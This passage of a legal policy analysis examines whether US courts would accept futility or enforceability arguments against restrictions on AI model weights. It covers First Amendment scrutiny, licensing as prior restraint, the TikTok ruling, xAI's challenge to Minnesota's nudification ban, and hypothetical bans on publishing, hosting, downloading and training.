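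Mark reaches a similar view by comparing weights to object code, and thinks the algorithms that engineers write to train models have a much better claim to protection. Mark's paper says the *Bernstein* appeal judges declined to protect object code, but they left the question open. The comparison may also overstate the case for protecting weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) explains that object code is mostly a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody writes a model's weights in that way. That article is about copyright, though, and it warns that free speech law may require a different degree of human control.

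Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, argue that weights are predominantly functional, so sharing them is conduct, not speech. They distinguish weights from a model's answers, which people read. They also note that security researchers treat weights as valuable assets that thieves want to steal. That last point proves little, since publishers also guard manuscripts, which are speech. The larger difficulty is that the appeals courts in *Junger* and the New York DVD case held that the First Amendment covered computer programs without asking whether they were mostly functional. The courts then applied a lower level of scrutiny because of what the programs did. If a court treated weights the same way, a government that proved them to be almost entirely functional would still face intermediate scrutiny.

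In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, argues for strict scrutiny by separating an AI system's algorithms from its weights. Algorithms are instructions, which courts have usually let governments restrict under intermediate scrutiny. A language model's weights, in this account, are data representing a huge collection of human speech that the developer has selected and arranged. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC's. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is itself expressive.

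Paradis responds to the objection that weights are unreadable numbers by noting that nobody can read the pits on a CD either. Music has no literal meaning, yet it has full protection. These are good replies to the claim that speech must be legible, but a CD player reproduces the song that the musicians recorded, while a model produces answers that neither its developer nor anyone else composed. Developers also now train models by rewarding them for completing tasks such as fixing software, which is hard to describe as selecting speech. The source-code cases give Paradis little help, because the judges protected code for what programmers communicated to each other through it, not for what had gone into it.

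Rozenshtein joined two other law professors, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, in defending a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, they argue that such laws restrict weights because of what the weights do, so courts should apply intermediate scrutiny at most. They accept that a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government would fail, and that a state would also lose if it rejected every developer's safety certificate unread or set standards so that nobody could meet them.

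But they would uphold a safety test that no current model could pass, as long as the state had not designed it to be impossible. They compare it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is valid even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. This leaves little room for a claim of impossibility, since a developer that says no known safeguard can stop determined users would, on their view, have to withhold the model.

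Courts seem most likely to apply intermediate scrutiny to a law that targets dangerous abilities. The courts in *Junger* and the DVD case chose that test after accepting that code was speech, and a court that doubted whether weights were speech might still assume they were and apply the same test.

### A licence before publication

How strictly a court reviews a restriction also depends on whether it applies before or after publication. A developer can publish and then defend itself against a law that punishes publication afterwards, but a licence requirement blocks publication until an official agrees. Requiring a licence for speech is therefore a prior restraint, as in *Bernstein*. Judges are suspicious of prior restraints because the official can suppress something without ever proving that it is harmful. A delay also suppresses it for as long as the delay lasts. If a developer's open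 model is five months ahead of its rivals and a licence takes 90 days, the developer loses three of those months even if the licence is granted.

The strictest version of the rule applies when the government tries to stop a particular publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A futility argument is strong under that standard, because one more copy of a public file will seldom be sure to cause such damage. The judge in the hydrogen bomb case thought the government had met the standard, but he also found that parts of the article were not public.

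A licensing system can survive if it has deadlines and access to a court, which the State Department's system lacked in *Bernstein*. Judges also expect standards clear enough to stop officials from refusing whatever they dislike. But in 2002 the Supreme Court held that Chicago's park permits did not need the full set of safeguards, because the city granted or denied them without regard to what people planned to say.

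A licence for AI weights could resemble either a film censor's approval or a park permit. If every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing needs a licence, and the licence depends on how well the company guards its servers, the system resembles Chicago's park permits. If officials ask the model about dangerous viruses and decide by reading its answers, they are looking at content. Mark expects a licensing system to involve some of both, and thinks the part that depends on content might have to pass strict scrutiny. Mark thinks it could pass because in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to teach peaceful negotiation to groups on a list of terrorist organisations, without requiring the government to prove that either group in the case was about to attack the United States.

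The 2018 export Act meets some of the requirements for a licensing system. Under the Act, decisions should be "expeditious" and applicants should learn why they were refused. But its 30-day target only expresses what Congress thinks officials should generally achieve, and section 4821 removes ordinary judicial review. If weights count as speech, an export licence for published weights would have much the same defects as the one in *Bernstein*.

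These safeguards give applicants a hearing where they can raise the enforceability objection. An official who must justify each refusal to a judge has to respond when an applicant argues that the same capability is already available from Hangzhou, a response the applicant might otherwise never get.

It is unclear whether AI model weights are speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing regime should have First Amendment protections even before courts settle the question. This is a sensible precaution for a government, since a court that later decided weights were speech would have one less reason to strike down the whole system. But the protections would also require officials to decide quickly and disclose reasons they might prefer to keep secret.

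In June 2026 President Trump ordered a framework for giving the government early access to leading models. Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order rests on broad discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Secret criteria would fail the requirement of clear standards. But companies join the framework voluntarily, at least formally, and a developer that agrees to delay a release has no government refusal to challenge in court.

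### What the TikTok ruling adds

The Supreme Court last fully considered a national security ban on a technology in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, decided on 17 January 2025, two days before the ban took effect. The appeals court had assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech. They applied intermediate scrutiny because the government's aim of keeping China from collecting data on 170 million American users was unrelated to what those users said.

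The TikTok ruling weakens Paradis's argument, which was published six months earlier. TikTok selects and arranges other people's speech, which is what Paradis thinks the developers of language models do. A law that named TikTok and threatened to shut it down still faced only the intermediate test, because the reason for the law was unrelated to content. A ban on weights that could help someone break into a bank could be defended on similar grounds.

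The Court gave Congress considerable deference. It accepted that Congress could reasonably infer that China might use TikTok to gather Americans' data, even if China had not yet done so. It also rejected the claim that the law was underinclusive because it left other apps alone, reasoning that TikTok's size, the amount of data it collected and its exposure to Chinese control justified treating it differently.

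Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but doubted that intermediate scrutiny was the right test, came closest to raising the enforceability objection. He did not know whether the law would achieve its aims, and he thought China might replace one surveillance app with another. He treated that as a doubt about the law's wisdom, not its constitutionality.

The TikTok law bound app stores and hosting companies, not users. Anyone with the app could keep it, but it would stop getting updates and eventually work badly. The justices did not ask how many people would keep using it. A downloaded model needs no updates to keep working, so a ban on distributing weights would have less effect on people who already had a copy.

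A government could not simply reuse the TikTok argument against Chinese open-weight models, because TikTok sends data to its owner, while a model that runs on an American company's computers need not send anything to China. Officials would have to rely on other dangers, such as hidden flaws in the software the model writes. If they objected that the model repeated Beijing's propaganda, a judge might well apply strict scrutiny because the objection would be to content. The government had also argued that China could secretly manipulate what Americans saw on TikTok, but the Supreme Court upheld the law on the data argument without ruling on that one, and it stressed that its holding was narrow.

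### Thorlin's narrow path

Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Some of these rulings concern free speech, and others make it harder for officials to act on old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required agencies to have clear permission from Congress before deciding questions of great economic and political importance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of statutes, and in February 2026 it held that the 1977 emergency law does not let the President impose tariffs.

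These rulings help challengers most when officials stretch the meaning of a word such as "export", and much less when Congress has plainly left a judgment to officials, such as which technologies are "essential to the national security". The export Act's exemption from ordinary review also makes it harder to get a court to consider either issue.

The Court has not been consistent about agency power. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), it upheld a federal rule on kits for home-made guns. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Update on VanDerStok “Deference”* (2025) reports that the Court appeared to adopt an "impossibly deferential" test for claims that an agency has exceeded its statute, and that government lawyers have argued for that test since. If judges accept it, Thorlin's path is wider for agency rules than it looks.

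The government would have the strongest case if Congress passed a new law that expressly covered weights and gave a reason unrelated to the content of models' output. Such a law would avoid the dispute over old statutes and, judging by the TikTok case, would probably face intermediate scrutiny at most. A licensing system would still need safeguards in case a court decided that weights are speech.

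| Claim | Test | Room for an enforceability objection |
|---|---|---|
| An export control is arbitrary | None in most cases, because the 2018 Act excludes ordinary review | Almost none in court, though officials must consider effectiveness for emerging technologies |
| Another agency's rule is arbitrary | Whether the agency gave adequate reasons at the time | Good, if the agency ignored evidence of evasion, but it can reissue the rule |
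| An export control exceeds the statute | Whether officials broke a specific prohibition | Little, because the dispute is over what the law covers |
| Officials gave no fair hearing | Due process, if the developer has a legal interest at stake | Indirect: a hearing lets the developer present the evidence |
| The law burdens weights, and weights are not speech | Rational basis | Practically none |
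| The law burdens weights as speech, for reasons unrelated to content | Intermediate scrutiny | Some, but courts defer to security forecasts and tolerate gaps |
| The law targets what a model says | Strict scrutiny | Good, if a milder measure would work as well |
| A licensing system restrains speech in advance | Clear standards, a short deadline and quick access to a court, with fewer safeguards if the licence ignores content | Little against the system itself, more against each refusal |
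| A court order stops one publication | Close to certain, immediate and irreparable harm | Very good, if the same weights are already public |

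## How would enforceability objections fare against each kind of AI restriction?

American courts have decided almost no cases about restrictions on AI weights, so a forecast has to start from a related dispute. The closest is a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Minnesota law on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photos of people into realistic nudes.

### xAI and the Minnesota law

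The law applies when software alters an image of an identifiable person to add an intimate body part that the original did not show, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe it was that person's. Companies may not let people access, download or use such software. *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a summary for state legislators, describes an exemption for tools that need substantial technical or artistic skill from a human creator. The text published by the Minnesota Legislature allows a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and victims can sue for up to three times their actual losses.

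Minnesota legislators passed the state's ban on AI nudification by 197 votes to one. xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool edits photographs, sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. Judge Donovan Frank, a federal trial judge, refused a temporary order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his reasons. He thought that a company that genuinely feared irreparable harm would not have waited nearly three months to sue. He also found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", since xAI did not dispute that Minnesota had an interest in curbing nudified images. He did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026).

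Frank then refused to suspend the law while xAI appealed (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, 2026). On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, suspended it anyway (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

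Rulings at this stage settle only whether a law operates while the case goes on. Frank's refusal depended on xAI's delay, so a company that sued the week the governor signed the bill might have done better. The appeals court's order weakly suggests that its judges saw a serious constitutional problem, because courts normally consider the challenger's chance of winning before they suspend a law, but it is unclear which problem they saw. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the same court had left Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes in force in February, partly because the challenger had waited 16 months.

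### Who raised evasion?

Accounts of Frank's ruling do not mention users turning to other tools, and xAI seems not to have pressed the point. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office noted that the company "does not argue that the statute is underinclusive". xAI had little reason to emphasize how easily people evade barriers, since it was telling the court that it had rigorous protections against nudification while suing users who it said had got past them.

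The state instead used evasion to defend the law. Its lawyers argued that prosecuting individual users works badly because the state must identify offenders and have jurisdiction over them, and more than half of victims do not know who made the images. They quoted *Grokster*, a 2005 Supreme Court case about file-sharing software, in which the justices thought that suing the distributor might be "the only practical alternative" when a great many users break the law. They also cited xAI's own figures. In 2026 the company had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the national centre for missing and exploited children, and police had made 244 arrests. The state argued that this proved existing laws were not enough. The figures are fair evidence that misuse was common, but weaker evidence that prosecution fails, since one offender can prompt many reports and arrests come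 months later.

A challenger could have argued that anyone can run an open-weight image model at home, where a Minnesota penalty on companies makes little difference. The state's own evidence included 16 "nudify" websites that drew 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, and some of their operators would presumably ignore the law. A challenger could also have attacked the exemption for skilled editing, since the state conceded that someone may still make the same picture in Photoshop. In the casino advertising case, exemptions weakened the case for a ban more than statistics on evasion could have. But Minnesota's exemption fits the law's purpose, because legislators were worried about speed and ease. One victim told them that a 12-year-old could make a fake nude of a classmate "in the time it takes to walk between classes". A judge would probably accept that editing photos by hand does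 not pose the same danger.

xAI's better complaint is close to impossibility. The law makes a company liable however careful it has been, so if 100 images slipped past its filters, it could owe up to $50 million. The state answered that xAI could switch the feature off, and Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that Grok had already changed in Minnesota before the September ruling. That undercuts any claim that the law achieves nothing, at least against a well-known supplier.

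The final outcome will probably depend on how much lawful material the law covers. The law makes no exception for consent. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), by Mike Masnick, cites legal commentator Kathryn Tewson's example that she could upload a photograph of herself in a sundress, ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and place the company in breach. Masnick adds that in 2020 Minnesota's highest court upheld a law against sharing intimate images because that law, unlike the new one, required intent and lack of consent.

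### An export licence for closed models

If the Commerce Department again requires a licence before foreigners can use a leading closed model, as it did in the June letter to Anthropic, the developer would argue displacement, saying that its foreign customers will move to a Chinese open-weight model that American officials cannot switch off.

Philip Karn's similar argument about encryption failed, and a developer today would face nearly the same obstacle because the 2018 export Act excludes ordinary judicial review. Evidence about where customers went would do little to support the constitutional and statutory claims that remain.

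The government also has a good factual answer, because it can cut off a hosted model almost completely, which it could never do with encryption software. Customers who move to a weaker model may lose the ability that worried the government, such as finding unknown security flaws. This answer weakens as open models catch up, so a control that made sense in June may be pointless by the following spring. Even then, there is perhaps a one in twenty chance that a court would end the control for that reason. The developer would do better to argue that using a model remotely does not "export" anything.

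Judges are less patient when they can examine the government's reasons. In early 2026 President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The judge's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". The whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions. An export letter that gives a company 90 minutes to comply may rest on an equally thin record, but a court could check only if it had the power to request that record.

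### A ban on publishing new weights

Litigation is more likely over a statute that bans companies from publishing the weights of models with some dangerous ability. Developers would argue that the ban is futile because people can already download foreign models that are just as good.

A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a ban on model weights, as judges did to encryption code and to DeCSS. The New York order against DeCSS survived although hundreds of other sites carried the program. The government might avoid that test, though. Minnesota's lawyers cited a 2026 decision in which the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and Pennsylvania, treated code for 3D-printed guns as not expressive. If weights are not expressive either, the ban would need only a rational basis, and evidence that it is futile would be irrelevant.

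The government's best answer is that nobody can recall a file after publication, while waiting only delays the developer. The Fifth Circuit accepted this argument in 2016 when it kept gun files offline. The argument is much less convincing if an equivalent model is already public, because what the government wants to prevent has in effect already happened.

The outcome of a close case could depend on where it is heard, because the Sixth Circuit read intermediate scrutiny more strictly in *Junger*. An Ohio developer that could prove a downloadable model from Hangzhou matched its own would have a serious claim in that circuit. Most other courts would probably follow the TikTok ruling and accept the government's forecast. Overall, there is perhaps a one-in-four chance that futility would be a main reason for striking the ban down.

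A ban on publishing every large model would be more vulnerable in court because of the honest users it affects. The government would cite *Green v. Department of Justice*, a 2024 appeals ruling that Minnesota's lawyers also relied on. The plaintiffs objected that a federal ban on breaking digital locks would stop a teacher from extracting a film clip for a class. The court answered that the teacher could use a DVD player. By the same reasoning, people who cannot download a model can rent a closed one. That alternative works for a student writing essays, but not for a hospital that is barred from sending patient records to an outside company.

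### One publication ban and four harms

Suppose a publication ban delays wide access to a powerful model by six months, until a foreign developer releases an equally powerful one. Without the ban, the model's casual users during those months would have been a million honest people and 10,000 who meant to abuse others, for example by making fake nudes. The ban stops 60% of casual users, while the other 40% find a leaked copy. It stops no foreign government, because governments steal the weights or train their own model.

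If the government pleads that kind of abuse, the futility claim fails because the ban stops 6,000 abusers for six months. But it also stops 600,000 honest users, and a judge would ask why Congress did not ban just the abusive feature, as Minnesota did. The ban would probably be struck down for restricting too much, even though it stops most of the abusers.

Now suppose the government says the model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and security teams with early access repair 150 a month. After six months, when everyone has an equal model, the teams have repaired 900 flaws and criminals can exploit only 100. Even criminals with leaked copies find fewer open flaws each month. A court would very likely uphold the ban on these facts. If the teams could repair only 20 a month, 880 flaws would remain after six months, and the government would have to explain what the delay was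 for. A deferential judge might still uphold the ban, but the developer would have a real argument.

The calculation changes again when lives are at risk. Suppose 50 of the abusers want help making a dangerous pathogen, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding within six months if they have the model. Without the ban, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5%. If the ban stops 30 of the 50, the chance falls to about 2%. A judge would take that reduction seriously, and would be unlikely to insist on precise proof when a mistake could kill thousands of people. But the 60% figure describes casual users, and people planning mass murder will look harder for a leaked copy. If all 50 find one, the risk stays at about 5%.

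Finally, the government might argue that foreign intelligence services will use the model against Americans, but the ban stops none of them. If nobody disputes this, the law does nothing to serve the government's interest, so it should fail even intermediate scrutiny. The government's best hope would be a judge who, like the one in Karn's case, refused to examine the facts.

Government lawyers therefore have a strong incentive to cite software flaws rather than spying as the reason for the restriction. They may not be free to choose, because a court applying more than rational basis review generally looks for the purposes Congress actually had. If the bill's sponsor spent the debate talking about Chinese spies, the developer would have an easier case.

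### Hosting and downloading foreign weights

Congress could forbid American cloud companies to host models from named Chinese developers. The cloud companies would reply that customers can download the weights and run them on their own machines. That is true of large firms with their own hardware, but not of the many businesses that rent access to a model.

The TikTok ruling is the nearest precedent, since that law also bound hosts and app stores rather than users. A hosting ban that Congress passed for security reasons would probably survive, with perhaps a one in ten chance that an enforceability objection would succeed. A ban the President imposed alone under the 1977 emergency law would be easier to challenge, but the dispute would be about that law's protection for informational materials, not whether the ban works.

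A ban on downloading would be harder to enforce, because no bank, host or chip seller is in a position to stop a student from copying a small model to a laptop. Officials would have to search private computers or make internet providers block the sites that carry the files, and people would soon post the files elsewhere under other names. The government could argue, as in the European piracy cases, that a barrier is good enough if it seriously discourages people.

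The harder problem for the government is that a download ban would add little to a hosting ban. Suppose that 90 of every 100 American users of a Chinese model rent it from a host and ten run it themselves. A hosting ban would affect the 90. If a download ban persuaded three of the other ten to stop, those three would probably be the most law-abiding, such as university researchers, including some who test Chinese models for hidden flaws, while any criminals would be among the seven who continued.

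Under intermediate scrutiny, a court would have to ask whether such a small gain justified the extra burden. The court might also see downloading a published file as closer to reading than running a cloud business is. If officials had complained about the model's political answers, the court could apply strict scrutiny. The unenforceability objection has perhaps a one-in-three chance of succeeding here, its best odds against any of the federal restrictions.

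### State laws with effects beyond the state

Against a state law, the same facts support an argument that compliance is impossible, and judges have been more receptive to that argument. If Minnesota extended its law to anyone who publishes an open-weight image model that people in the state then use for nudification, a publisher in Texas could be sure of complying only by not publishing. Anyone who downloads the model can pass it on, so the publisher cannot tell where it will end up. Minnesota has a little under 2% of the US population, so about 60 Americans would lose access to the model for every Minnesotan the law protected.

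The publisher would rely on the dormant Commerce Clause and on the Utah ruling about visitors who hide their location. Minnesota's best answer, drawn from the pork case, would be that judges have no way to weigh a child's dignity against a software company's costs. That is a good answer when an outside firm can sell one version in Minnesota and another in Texas, or stop selling in Minnesota. A publisher of model weights can't do either, so it would have a better than even chance of winning.

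A hosted tool such as Grok is easier to regulate, because the company can sort most visitors by location. A state law that required only reasonable efforts would probably survive, but Minnesota's present version has no such limit. If someone in Minneapolis used a VPN to appear to be in Chicago, the company could still owe up to $500,000 per image, compared with $2,500 per violation in Utah. The Utah judge objected to holding companies strictly liable for knowing where their users are. His reasoning would apply more strongly to Minnesota's law, although the ruling does not bind courts there.

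### A limit on training runs

A cap on the computing used to train a model is probably the safest of these restrictions in court. Developers would argue that foreign rivals will train larger models anyway, and that the cap will limit abilities less each year as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a training run at the cap could match one that originally needed eight times as much computing.

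That is a serious objection to the policy. But if the judge saw training as an industrial process, the court would apply the rational basis test, under which such evidence counts for little (*FCC v. Beach Communications*). The government could also cite the casino case, where Chief Justice Rehnquist was willing to tolerate gaps in rules that regulate an industry itself. Some developers would argue that training is a step in producing speech, which might lead the court to apply intermediate scrutiny. Even then, the government could point out that the rule is easy to enforce against the few American companies able to break it. Dealing with foreign developers by treaty, or not at all, would not make the domestic rule invalid.

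The odds that a court would strike down such a cap because it cannot work are below one in twenty, though a badly drafted one could fail for other reasons. If an agency imposed it under an old statute, a court would ask whether Congress had clearly given the agency that power. If Congress banned models with vaguely defined "precursor" traits, developers could argue that they did not know what the law forbade.

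### What evidence would a judge want?

Both governments and companies have brought too little evidence to court in AI cases. xAI failed to block California's training-data law in March 2026 partly because it relied on what the judge called "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). Minnesota's lawyers made a similar complaint about xAI, which had supported its claim of harm with only one declaration and a copy of one policy. The government's four-page memorandum about Anthropic also offered too little support.

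In a case about weights, four kinds of evidence would matter most.

- The delay gained. This is the time between the date on which the developer would have published and the date on which an equal model becomes freely available. The comparison should use the ability that worries the government, because a foreign model can match an American one at writing software and still be much worse at biology. The government should also show what anyone would do with the time.
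- Who is stopped. A single percentage is nearly useless, as the example of the publication ban shows. A court needs separate estimates for casual users, criminals and foreign governments, and ideally a survey of what people used before and after a similar restriction.
- Which chokepoints exist. The government should say which hosts, chip sellers or developers account for most of the use, and whether American law can reach them. Records showing that a supplier changed its product, as Grok reportedly did in Minnesota, are better than predictions.
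- What lawful use is lost. Challengers should count the people who lose access and show why a substitute would not do. The hospital that cannot send records to an outside company is more persuasive than a general claim about innovation.

Much of this evidence would be out of date within months, and some of it would be secret. A government that has tested a model in a classified laboratory may offer to show the results only to the judge, which would leave the developer unable to challenge them.

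### Why the forecast may be wrong

These odds assume that judges will treat AI much as they treated encryption and pirated films. The best reason to doubt this is that futility is now easier to prove. Karn could not show what foreign spies were using, because only the National Security Agency knew. A developer today can download a rival's model, run both models on the same tasks and bring the scores to court. If the scores match and any competent laboratory could repeat the test, a judge may find it hard to dismiss the matter as a question of foreign policy. The government could still answer, sometimes correctly, that scores do not measure what a criminal can do in practice.

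AI models also have more lawful uses than earlier technologies such as DeCSS, which did one thing. A language model translates letters, writes software and explains medical test results, and a ban on its weights would remove those uses along with the dangerous ability. A court could count that loss against the ban, as the Philadelphia judge did with the innocent sites that Pennsylvania's blocks cut off, and count the ease of evasion against it as well. That would raise the odds against bans on publishing and downloading well above one in four or one in three, but would make little difference to a cap on training or a control on closed models.

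The speed of AI development makes these outcomes harder to predict. The litigation over the Child Online Protection Act lasted ten years, while an open model may match a closed one within months. A ban on a particular model could be obsolete before trial, so the preliminary injunction ruling would often matter most, and the court may never discuss whether the ban works at that stage. xAI lost at that stage in September partly because it had waited three months, which is half of the head start in the publication example. Four weeks later it won a suspension, which was granted in one sentence without explanation.

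The forecast could also overstate challengers' chances. Judges have deferred most when the danger was greatest, as with the hydrogen bomb article. If somebody used an open-weight model to cause a disaster, courts might well accept evidence for the next ban that they would reject today.
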